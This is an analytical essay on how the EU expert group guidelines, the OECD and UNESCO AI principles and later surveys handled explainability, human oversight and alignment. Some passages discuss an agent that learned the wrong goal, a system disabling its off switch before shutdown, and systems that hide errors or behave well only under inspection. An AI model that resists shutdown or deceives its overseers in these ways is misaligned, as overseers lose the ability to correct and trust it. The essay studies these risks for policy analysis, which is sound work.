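If a program refuses a woman housing benefit, she needs to know both why it refused her and which official is responsible. She may learn that the program relied on an old address but find that no official has the job of correcting it. Even if she has the name of a responsible official, neither of them may be able to find the mistake without knowing the reason for the refusal.

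The combination also has a drawback, because an organisation can do well on accountability while its model remains opaque. The draft already noted that records can show how a decision came about without always showing why. The final text acknowledges that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output, and that organisations may then have to rely on traceability, auditability and openness about what the system can do. These measures are a reasonable substitute for an explanation when a benefits claimant wants a decision corrected, but a poor one when an engineer wants to know what goals a model has learned, because an audit trail records only what the system did.

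The definition of explainability changed in the same direction. The December draft defined it as the capability to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which systems decide and learn, which is close to interpretability. The final text in April defined it as the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as where to use it. This dropped the explicit reference to inspecting mechanisms, which was relevant to engineers, but offered the people affected an explanation of choices that inspecting a model would not reveal.

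Under the final text, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how an AI system reached its decision if the system significantly affects their lives. Klöver and Fanta found it unclear how anyone would meet this demand while researchers were still looking for a solution. Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien, a member of the group, told them that its work had above all shown that the subject needed more research. The concession about opaque models therefore has a technical explanation, independent of lobbying or the length of the list.

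### The passage on long-term risks

Section 5.5 of the draft, "Potential longer-term concerns", opened with a notice in bold that the subject had proved "highly controversial" and that the members had not agreed on it. The drafters then named three developments that might be very improbable but very harmful: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make and act on their own moral judgements) and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

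Footnote 20 explained the last of these. An AGI able to build a more powerful successor "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully implemented those values, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same. The coin agent, by contrast, had learned the wrong goal from the start. Suppose a system begins with the right goals and each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving them. The chance that they survive 100 redesigns is about 37 percent.

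The drafters asked for resources to reduce uncertainty about such risks and wrote that research on self-improving AGI should adhere to "safety conditions", but they did not specify the conditions or name anyone who had to act. None of this appeared in the ten requirements or the assessment list, so a company could have answered every question on that list without considering these risks.

The final text still recommends regular assessment of long-term concerns in a short passage near the end, but it omits the draft's explanation of how a system might lose alignment. Klöver and Fanta's report that the section had disappeared apart from a hint in a footnote is therefore inaccurate. According to a footnote, some members count AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among the long-term concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic.

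This outcome matches Smuha's account of the debate. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether those risks included AGI and artificial moral agents, and debated the question until the last hour of the last meeting. The result is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, because the members agreed to monitor long-term risks without agreeing on which risks to monitor.

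Klöver and Fanta report that the opposition came from ethicists, and that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. Their article gives no source for this, and two people can hardly account for the "many others" in the footnote. Smuha's article supports part of the story, since she writes that divisions between members on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow stakeholder groups. The evidence therefore doesn't support the view that industry imposed this deletion on the ethicists.

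There were reasonable arguments for cutting the passage in 2019. The drafters called the concerns speculative and placed them in "the very distant future". The guidelines were supposed to tell practitioners what to do, and a hospital buying diagnostic software could do nothing about self-improving AGI. The group also had only nine months and nine meetings to finish the guidelines while working on a second report, so time spent on artificial consciousness left less time for surveillance or discrimination.

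The Commission welcomed the guidelines in a formal Communication within weeks, which Smuha says rarely happens with the work of expert groups. It might well have withheld that support if members of the group had publicly resigned rather than agreed to the text.

Those who wanted to keep the passage could point to the size of the possible harm. If one harm is certain and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening but would be 10,000 times as bad, the expected harm from the second is ten times as large. The draft's recommendation did not depend on this calculation, so it could withstand a sceptic's objection that nobody knew the probability. Putting some resources into learning more makes most sense when the probability is unknown, and according to another footnote in the draft, the probability of very rare events "is not computable using scientific methods". Keeping the passage would also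 have had few drawbacks. It took up about half a page, it placed no duty on companies, and readers could already see from the notice above it that members disagreed. Any member who still objected could have written a dissent.

The passage also combined the worry that machines might become conscious with the worry that a self-improving system's goals might drift. Someone can doubt the first and still take the second seriously, so combining them made the worry about alignment easier to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta, who were sympathetic to the passage, summarised it as a warning about systems that develop their own consciousness or morality and called these scenarios familiar from science fiction, without mentioning alignment. Keeping only footnote 20 and the notice of disagreement would have addressed much of the case for deletion, though it might not have satisfied the members who were ready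 to leave.

### The red lines

Another dispute concerned red lines, the uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define them. They held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and covert AI systems.

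According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl played down the risks of AI and made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger and Pachl's account needs some caution, because they lost this argument and Smuha does not mention it in the article.

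The December draft does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". It covers all four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a notice that members had not agreed how far each was a concern. Industry had probably won the argument over the wording before the public saw any text, so comparing the two published versions misses much of what Metzinger objected to.

The final text also weakened a clause on citizen scoring, though that clause did not concern alignment, oversight or explainability. The draft's section on fundamental rights prohibited the practice outright: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final text allows scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. An outsider could have checked compliance with the draft by finding out whether a government scored its citizens,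 but under the final text would have to argue with the government about what is proportionate.

In the section on trade-offs, as Smuha quotes it, the final guidelines describe some rights as absolute and give human dignity as the example. They also say that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger therefore went too far when he said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. But the guidelines leave the developer to decide, in the first instance, whether an acceptable trade-off exists, while Metzinger and Bergmann's list would have settled that question for particular uses.

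### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called the wider practice "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent legislation. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes an op-ed in which Metzinger described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also as the best in the world on the subject. He found the abstract principles at least acceptable, but thought that the group had destroyed the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, was also disappointed.

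The complaint about case studies concerns four that the draft had promised, on healthcare, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Smuha writes that the group ran out of time to test its assessment list on such cases and persuaded the Commission to run a trial with outside organisations instead. The trial closed in December 2019. A revised list followed in July 2020, when, according to the European Commission, the group's mandate ended.

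Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and that this suited Digitaleurope. The pause cannot have caused a long delay, because the group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019 and, according to the draft, they were due in May. The same 52 experts, half of them from industry, used the recommendations to call on the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns", and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

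The guidelines did not prevent a law. The AI Act has binding requirements of its own, and its Recital 27 lists the guidelines' seven requirements as non-binding principles. The broader part of Metzinger's charge, that companies gained time from the general enthusiasm for ethics in those years, may still be true, but it is much harder to test.

### Veto and gradual vagueness

Between December and April, the group weakened the clause on scoring by adding conditions, and a reader who saw only the final text might not suspect that there had been a ban. The group also removed footnote 20's explanation of lost alignment entirely, after an open argument, and left a footnote recording the argument. The removal looks like a veto because the group worked by consensus and there were reported threats to withdraw, although the rules allowed a vote as a last resort.

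If the dilution claim is right, commitments soften gradually as a list broadens. A veto instead happens when a few members object strongly and the others need their signatures, and it can remove a social clause as easily as a technical one. Smuha names the principle of beneficence as another of the group's most controversial subjects. The final text also dropped that principle, reducing the total from five to four, although some of the principle's content returned in the requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

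A purely technical list would probably have lost footnote 20 too if the same 52 people had written it. They disagreed about whether self-improving AGI was a realistic prospect, and taking privacy and fairness off the agenda would not have changed anyone's mind. A committee of safety researchers would very likely have kept the footnote, as the selected attendees at Asilomar kept their principle on self-improving systems, but more because of who the members were than because the subject was narrower. IEEE, an engineers' organization, also left the chapter on AGI out of its 2019 edition, though it said the reason was timing.

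A technical list would also have needed the concession on explainability, since in 2019 nobody could reliably say why a large neural network had produced a particular output. Breadth probably mattered in two ways. A document about consumers, workers and patients brings in representatives of all of them and of the companies that serve them, many of whom have no reason to push for a footnote about AGI. The complaint about distraction also depended on breadth, because a list confined to the safety of AI systems would have had no section on citizen scoring for the footnote to draw attention from.

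## 2018 to 2024: the OECD principles, their adoption by the G20, and UNESCO's own Recommendation

Forty-two governments adopted the OECD's Recommendation on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU group published its final guidelines, which had needed the agreement of only 52 experts. The OECD revised its principles in 2024 and explained many of the changes, so readers can compare the two versions clause by clause. The revision weakened the explainability clause with new qualifications and added a safety clause that comes close to what engineers mean by corrigibility.

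### From expert group to ministers

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to set up a group of experts, who would work out which principles could encourage people to trust and adopt AI. According to the OECD, the group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February. The committee drafted a Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, about a month after the experts' last meeting. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, who took part for civil society, writes that agreement came at about 4 p.m. on the second day (Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*).

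The OECD listed 55 participants. National delegations accounted for 31 of them and the European Commission for two, so public authorities had three fifths of the places. Industry had half the places in the EU group. The OECD's business advisory committee had four members and the trade unions two. The invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia had two members, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and China had none. The group's chair, the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that would turn its work into a legal text.

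The OECD's and the Berkman Klein Center's accounts of the drafting don't show who chose the wording on oversight. The OECD's drafting history gives dates, places and the bodies involved, but it doesn't attribute any sentence to a particular member or government. Two researchers from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center belonged to the expert group, and the Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) adds only that the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles. The OECD's description of the group's published deliberations highlights the definition of an AI system and the stages of its lifecycle, each of which had its own subgroup.

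The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) first published its priorities for AI in 2017 and listed them again in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its account of the first meeting. The committee wanted "human-in-command requirements including the right of explanation", audits of machine-learning techniques for bias and security risks, and funding for workers whose jobs AI would change. The Recommendation has no human-in-command requirement, but it asks governments to ensure a "fair transition" for workers, including through social dialogue. In *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"*, TUAC warmly welcomed that clause and said that algorithmic transparency and liability, among other matters, still needed attention.

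The unions' support looks something like issue linkage, since the text met their demand on jobs better than their demand on control. But their support is weak evidence for coalition broadening, because the clause on jobs did not create their interest in oversight. They had wanted people in command of AI before the drafting began.

TUAC (2019) reported that the ministers who adopted the principles failed to reach consensus on a substantive joint declaration at the same meeting, and that the chair issued an informal summary instead. The AI principles were easier to agree on, partly because the committee had settled the text in March and partly because it was not legally binding.

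### Oversight in the two versions

The 2024 revision changed all three of the provisions that matter most here.

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, 1.2(b) | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and unintended uses |
| Explainability, 1.3 | Information to help affected people understand an outcome; for those adversely affected, plain information on factors and logic as a basis for challenging it | Plain information on inputs, factors, processes "and/or logic", "where feasible and useful"; separately, information that enables a challenge |
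| Safety, 1.4 | No unreasonable safety risk; AI actors ensure traceability and manage risks | No unreasonable safety or security risk; mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems; mechanisms to protect information integrity |

The 2019 text did not define "human determination". The Berkman Klein Center's summary paraphrased it as "enabling human intervention where necessary", which suggests a person who steps in occasionally. "Human agency and oversight" is clearer and matches the heading of the first requirement in the EU guidelines.

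The answers to the four questions hardly changed, and oversight is still only an example of a safeguard. The main addition is a list of risks the safeguards should address: use outside the intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse. These all concern how people use a system, but the coin agent described earlier pursued the wrong goal without anyone misusing it. The list isn't exhaustive, so the clause can cover a case like this, but nothing in it would prompt an organisation to look for one.

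The OECD (2024) had described a stronger clause in its report to ministers on the principles' first five years. It suggested that the principle could call for "robust" safeguards, "including" the capacity for human agency and oversight throughout the AI lifecycle. An organisation without any oversight would not have complied with that wording. The report is dated 24 April 2024 and ministers adopted the weaker wording on 3 May, but the difference doesn't show that anyone weakened the clause in those nine days, because the report was explaining the changes rather than drafting them.

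The same report uses "alignment" in both its social and technical senses. Under the human rights principle, it describes governments' efforts at "values-alignment by promoting human rights and human-centred values". It also reports questionnaire results in which aligning AI systems' objectives with human values is among the leading policy priorities for advanced AI, behind governance, responsible use and the safety of people. Few governments may have answered, since the report's charts for two related questions are based on 17 and seven responses. Even so, some governments evidently considered technical alignment important by 2024, though the revised principles still don't mention it.

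### Explanations for the people affected

The explainability principle still concerns disclosure, not interpretability, but the revision made it more specific in some respects and easier to avoid in others.

Suppose a letting agency uses a program to score prospective tenants and rejects a woman because her score is low. Under the 2019 text, the agency should give her plain information on the factors and logic behind the result, so that she can challenge it. The 2024 text adds the sources of the data, which could help her if the program has confused her with someone else. It also extends the plain information to everyone affected, including accepted applicants.

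But the agency now has to provide this information only "where feasible and useful", and the clause doesn't specify who decides what is useful. "And/or" lets the agency describe the factors and leave out the logic. A separate clause still entitles the woman to information that enables a challenge, without that condition, but it no longer mentions plain language, factors or logic.

The 2019 text refers to a system's "outcome" and the 2024 text to its "output", a smaller change that may also matter. The woman's score is certainly an output. The refusal is arguably an outcome, but a person at the agency made that decision, so the agency could claim that it only has to explain the score to her.

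The OECD explains the revision of this principle only as a clarification of the information that AI actors should provide, and gives no reason for the new qualifying phrase. A technical reason is plausible, because the revised clause also covers "content", meaning the text, images and sound that generative AI produces. A scoring program may have a short list of factors, but nobody can give a comparable list for a paragraph written by a large language model. A phrase limited to generated content would have dealt with that difficulty, but the one that ministers adopted also applies to scoring programs.

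### A clause on undesired behaviour

Clause 1.4(b), added in 2024, applies to AI systems that could cause undue harm or that show "undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should "ensure" that overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning such a system is possible when necessary. The OECD's report traces the clause to discussions about people losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. A safety meeting thus influenced a list that ranges from labour rights to environmental sustainability. This counts against a simple version of the dilution claim, that broad lists only lose technical content over time.

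The clause resembles corrigibility in two ways. First, "undesired behaviour" covers more than accidents and misuse. The coin agent caused no harm and was not misused, but the clause would still apply because its makers did not want it to run to the coin's old place. Second, the three remedies closely match the abilities that people lack when they lose control of a system, which the EU's code of practice describes as directing, modifying and shutting down a model. Repair is especially important because it lets people correct a system's wrong goal, whereas an off switch only stops the system.

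The main omission is the system's own reaction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can disable the switch before anyone presses it, whereas the clause about mechanisms seems to be written for a machine that stays passive. Because the mechanisms must "ensure" that people can override the system, a strict auditor might fairly reject a switch that the system can disable. But the clause doesn't require a test in which the system has both an opportunity and a reason to resist, so a less strict auditor could accept a single press of the button during a demonstration.

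The mechanisms also depend on someone noticing the behaviour. A system that conceals its errors, or behaves well only during inspections, would give its operators no reason to intervene, and the clause doesn't require anyone to look for such behaviour. The clause also doesn't specify who must find the behaviour undesired. A company might be content with a chatbot that keeps lonely users talking all night, even if the users' families object.

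In its introduction to the current text, the OECD describes systems that can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned "by human interaction". The clause omits those words, so one program that shuts down another could satisfy it. This may be sensible where events move too fast for people, but it isn't human oversight in the usual sense. The clause also doesn't say who is responsible for the mechanism, which leaves a gap when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The developer can't decommission copies on other people's computers, and each person running a copy can say that the developer was responsible for the mechanism.

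The adopted clause added "safely" and "as appropriate" to the description in the OECD's report. "As appropriate" is a standard qualifier, but "safely" is an improvement, because switching off a system that controls a power grid could do more damage than leaving it on for another hour.

### Risk management moves to accountability

In 2019 the safety principle also covered traceability and risk management. AI actors were to keep track of datasets, processes and decisions, and to apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle". In 2024 the OECD moved both duties to principle 1.5, on accountability, explaining that they apply to all the principles, not only safety. This is reasonable, since a lender, for example, needs records of its data to find discrimination as well as malfunctions.

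The duties remained after the move and were in some ways expanded. AI actors must still manage risks systematically at every phase, and they should now also adopt responsible business conduct, which includes working with suppliers and users as appropriate. However, the list of risks changed from privacy, digital security, safety and bias in 2019 to harmful bias, labour rights, intellectual property and human rights in 2024, with safety listed under human rights. A firm could now spend most of its risk budget on copyright claims and still be addressing a risk listed in the clause.

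The two sentences that moved were the only ones in the safety principle that named who must act. The three parts of the 2024 version of 1.4 begin with "AI systems should" or "Mechanisms should". Judged by the second of the four questions, the safety principle therefore lost content in the same revision that gave it a strong clause on correction. The rest of the Recommendation makes up for some of this loss, because it calls on all AI actors to implement every principle according to their roles, and 1.5 makes them accountable for doing so. But "according to their roles" doesn't settle whether a developer or a hospital that bought its product must build the override.

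### The G20 and the wider membership

The first 42 governments were those of the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, which AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) names as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. G20 ministers endorsed the principles 18 days later, on 9 June 2019, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At their Osaka summit the same month, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles that were drawn from the OECD's and, like them, non-binding. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) points out that this brought in China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the OECD.

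The breadth of the OECD principles may have helped them win G20 endorsement, since a text on growth, jobs and fairness has something for almost any government. Japan's role as summit host is at least as good an explanation, since Japan had called for international discussion of AI at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016 and had contributed its own draft guidelines to the OECD's work. Nobody offered the G20 a text limited to safety and oversight, so there is no way to tell whether China and Russia would have refused one. Endorsement did not commit any G20 government to spend money on oversight or alignment.

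By December 2023 the OECD counted 46 adherents to the principles, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also lists Uruguay. Singapore, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all had seats in the drafting group, but only Singapore was on the 2023 list.

The principles led to lasting institutions. The OECD set up an AI policy observatory and a network of experts in 2020, a working party on AI governance in 2022, and an expert group on AI futures in 2023. According to the OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023), the expert group's three co-chairs were Francesca Rossi, the German official Michael Schönstein and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell's role is better evidence for coalition broadening than the number of signatures, because it gave a prominent alignment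 researcher a continuing position in an organisation concerned mainly with economic policy. The evidence would be stronger if the group had drafted the clause on undesired behaviour, but the OECD attributes that clause to the discussions around the safety summits.

### The definition that legislators borrowed

The most widely reused part of the Recommendation is its definition of an AI system, which is separate from the principles. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The November 2023 version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

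The earlier definition assumed that a system's objectives are the ones people give it. This assumption fails when a system is misaligned, as with the coin agent, which learned a different objective from the one its makers had defined. The new wording allows for objectives that a system picked up in training and that nobody wrote down. The OECD made the change for technical accuracy, and the definition doesn't require anyone to check what a system's implicit objectives are, but it is still the closest the document comes to recognising the alignment problem.

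According to the OECD's report, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty, adopted the updated definition. The definition in a law determines which products the duties apply to, so a few words agreed at the OECD can affect far more companies than an unenforced principle. Legislators who wanted their rules to work across borders probably found the definition more attractive because many governments supported it. But they could adopt it without accepting any of the principles, and it was useful because it was drafted carefully on a narrow technical question. This evidence fits the claim about drafting detail better than either claim about breadth.

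### UNESCO

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. One of its officials, Moez Chakchouk, had sat in the OECD's expert group. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) reports that 193 states adopted the Recommendation and lists transparency and explainability among its ten principles. Implementation is voluntary, according to the OECD's entry, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

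UNESCO made human oversight and determination a separate principle, whereas the OECD mentions oversight as an example. Under UNESCO's principle, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This is easier to check than the OECD's clause, because an outsider could find out whether a hospital or an army lets a program make such decisions. UNESCO's document is therefore firmer on this point, even though it has twice as many principles as the OECD's and several times as many signatories. However, its rule restricts what people may delegate and doesn't address whether a system will accept correction afterwards.

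The wide agreement settled less about explainability, because a government could support it without agreeing with any other government on what counts as an explanation. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* treats UNESCO's adoption as a sign of broad consensus among governments, but describes international collaboration on the subject as still under negotiation. Whether the consensus would lead to a unified standard depended on later cooperation.

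### After the 2024 revision

The OECD's 2026 edition of the Recommendation lists no revision after May 2024. The next report to the OECD's council is due within five years of that revision, so it could come as late as May 2029. The previous report found that governments' main difficulty was turning general principles into practical measures. By then or soon afterwards, Costa Rica had prompted work on a toolkit to help with this, which officials presented at a public session in June 2025 (Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025)).

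A year later, in a submission to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the OECD (2026) said the toolkit was still forthcoming. The submission promotes the definition of an AI system as a shared reference for governments. It places human oversight under principle 1.2, with human rights, and does not mention the clause on overriding and repairing systems.

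## 2019 to 2022: counting the lists and disputing their worth

While the OECD and UNESCO were winning governments' support, researchers began to compare the existing lists. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, collected 27 proposals from governments, companies and non-profit groups, and by 2023 another team had collected 200. The surveys found wide agreement on fairness, privacy and transparency. Their results on alignment and human oversight are much harder to interpret, because the researchers had to decide which clauses expressed the same principle, and their categories mostly did not match the distinctions that matter to engineers. Meanwhile, philosophers disputed whether the lists did any good.

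### How the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents through link collections, Google searches and the reference lists of documents they already had. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 codes, about a third of them concerning ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise with 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found no principle common to all. They reported that the guidelines tended to agree on generic principles but to "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

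Fjeld and colleagues (2020), at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted 36 documents into eight themes for *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose 22 guidelines he considered influential and marked a topic as present only if a document discussed it for at least a paragraph, except in very short documents. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, combined two existing collections with their own searches, sorted 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 groups of principles, and released the data.

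| Share of documents naming | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (22) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% | Among the top five |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% | 69% |
| Explainability | 87%, with transparency | 94%, with transparency | 45% | Among the top five, with transparency and auditability |
| Human control | No category | 69% | 55%, with auditing | No category |
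| Safety | 71%, as avoiding harm | 81%, with security | 73%, with cybersecurity | 78%, with reliability and trustworthiness |

The surveys' samples overlap, so their findings confirm each other less strongly than the table might suggest. Both Jobin's and Hagendorff's samples include the Asilomar list, the EU guidelines and IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Six of Hagendorff's 22 entries come from only two organisations. Four are reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two are versions of the IEEE guide.

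Second-hand figures also need care. Corrêa and colleagues report that Hagendorff found privacy in 77 percent of guidelines, but the count in his published article is 18 of 22, or 82 percent. They seem to have divided the 17 from his 2019 preprint, which covered 21 guidelines, by the 22 in the published article.

The choice of categories affected the count for explainability most. Hagendorff counted it separately from transparency and found it in 10 documents, against 16 for transparency. The other teams combined the two. Jobin and colleagues' transparency category covers many kinds of disclosure, including how much an organisation invests in AI, so a government could count towards the 87 percent by promising to publish its AI budget. That figure is a poor measure of support for explaining decisions to people, and a worse one of support for interpretability. Hagendorff's stricter counting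 rule probably lowered his figures as well, but he applied it to both topics.

The count for safety has a similar problem. Jobin and colleagues placed safety under non-maleficence, the avoidance of harm, and found that the documents mostly used harm to mean discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. A company's document could promise only to prevent discrimination and still be counted in the 71 percent that included non-maleficence.

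### An appeal and an off switch

The same thing can happen with human control, as an invented sample of ten lists shows. Four lists include only a right to ask a human official to reconsider a decision, such as a refused loan. Two include only a requirement that an operator be able to shut a system down. One includes both provisions, and three include neither. A researcher who counted the provisions separately would find appeals in five lists and shutdown in three, while one who combined them into a single category called "human control" would find it in seven. That looks like an emerging consensus, but two lists picked at random from the seven have a 38 percent chance of having neither provision in common.

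Widening the category can only increase the count. If one of the three remaining lists includes a principle like Asilomar principle 16, under which people choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, a researcher could count that list too and report 80 percent.

An appeal and an off switch are poor substitutes for each other. The applicant rejected by the bank's program needs someone to reconsider her loan, while an operator whose trading program is placing thousands of wrong orders a minute needs to stop it.

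The published surveys grouped these provisions differently. Fjeld and colleagues' theme of human control covers human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and a catch-all group for control in general. They put the ability to appeal under accountability, whereas Jobin and colleagues placed appeals and redress under justice and fairness. Hagendorff put oversight, control and auditing in one row. None of the four surveys has a category for the power to shut a system down, so they don't show how many lists included it.

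The surveys also record what a document covers, but not how firmly. The OECD's clause 1.2(b) mentions oversight only as an example of a safeguard, yet it would count as much as a duty to keep trained staff in a control room. The OECD's score for explainability would also stay the same after the 2024 revision, which added "where feasible and useful" to the clause. The surveys therefore can't show whether broad lists dilute their technical commitments. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* observes that such studies have mainly looked for convergence, a purpose that favours wide categories. Jobin and colleagues qualified their headline numbers by stressing that the documents differ over what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to implement it.

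### Where alignment went

Jobin and colleagues listed "aligning AI with human values" under beneficence, as one strategy for promoting good. They cited two documents for it, Dubai's AI principles and the second version of IEEE's guide, but not the Asilomar list, which was in their sample and has a principle on exactly this subject. Fjeld and colleagues found a theme they called the promotion of human values in 69 percent of documents. It covers human flourishing, access to technology and benefits to society. They put consideration of long-term effects under professional responsibility. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a clause about the goals a system has learned.

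Corrêa and colleagues did include a category called "human-centeredness/alignment", but they describe it as a "catch-all" that documents often define by listing other things people value, such as freedom and privacy. One example is IBM's advice to design AI around the norms and values of its user group, which at least identifies whose values count, as Francesca Rossi wanted. Another document in the category recommends grounding the design of AI in people and using data collected in ways they have agreed to. Even a high count for this category would be weak evidence of support for technical alignment.

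Hagendorff's table has no row for alignment or advanced AI. In the preprint (Hagendorff, 2019), he wrote that the most striking omission was that no guideline discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". This was wrong, because his sample included the Asilomar list and the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which both cover such risks, and the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. He also dates the EU guidelines to 2018, the year of the draft with the disputed passage. The OpenAI Charter is entirely about AGI, and *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) has a heading "Long-Term Safety".

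His counting rule doesn't explain the mistake, because he counted even brief mentions in very short documents, and by his count the Asilomar list has 646 words and the Charter 441. One could partly defend the preprint's wording, since a misaligned system need not be malevolent, but the published article says more simply that the guidelines do not discuss AGI. There Hagendorff no longer calls the omission striking and places it among those "that can be justified", because the technology was "purely speculative", though he adds that guidelines could consider prohibiting some such research. He suggests that guidelines leave AGI out because computer scientists write most of them, and that "real" experts find the idea rather absurd. This explanation doesn't easily account for the AI researchers who signed the Asilomar principles. Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless repeat, as one of his findings,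 that the guidelines do not discuss long-term risks.

Corrêa and colleagues assigned each document to one of three classes according to the problems that motivated it. About 47 percent dealt mainly with short-term problems, 52 percent with both short-term and long-term ones, and 1.5 percent, or three documents, mainly with long-term ones such as misaligned AGI. The researchers found this lack of attention to long-term problems alarming. But the 1.5 percent is easy to misread, because it counts only documents devoted mainly to the long term and doesn't show how many broad lists contain technical clauses. A broad list with a strong clause on existential risk belongs in the 52 percent, along with lists whose only long-term concerns are job losses or environmental damage.

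The long-term class also groups misaligned AGI with sentient AI, much as the EU draft did. Corrêa and colleagues describe such problems as "hypothetical or, at best, uncertain". That may have been fair for AGI, but the coin agent was already misaligned, and researchers who treat misalignment as a problem of future systems will miss cases like it.

### Whether principles change anything

The strongest case for doubting the lists came from a comparison with medicine, whose ethical principles many of them had borrowed. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks what makes such principles work for doctors. It has no common aim comparable to the patient's health and no duty to put the people affected first. It also has no long professional history that gives abstract norms a settled meaning, few proven methods for turning principles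 into practice, and weak legal and professional accountability. Engineers usually have no licence that they could lose for ignoring a list of principles, whereas a doctor who ignores a patient's refusal of treatment may lose the right to practise.

A list devoted entirely to alignment would face the same difficulties, and the shortage of methods would be worse because in 2019 nobody had a reliable way to check what goals a large model had learned. Mittelstadt's argument therefore supports the claim that institutions matter more than a list's breadth.

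Hagendorff also asked whether guidelines change what people in the field decide, and answered, "No, most often not." His main evidence is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018), who presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with eleven ethical scenarios. Some participants saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and others did not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in their answers to any scenario, for students or professionals.

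Hagendorff concludes from this that codes have almost no effect, but the experiment was small enough to have missed a moderate one. If half the professionals saw the code and opinion on a yes-or-no question was evenly divided, the two groups would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the result to be significant. The participants also read the code only once, with no employer or regulator enforcing it, so the experiment is a fair test of a document posted on a website but a poor test of one that a ministry uses to decide what to buy.

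Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling the principles meaningless because people dispute their content, isolated because the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Corrêa and colleagues offer some support for the last charge. In their sample, 98 percent of documents relied on non-binding guidance, and fewer than one in five government documents proposed binding rules. Only 2 percent of all documents contained practical tools for carrying out the principles.

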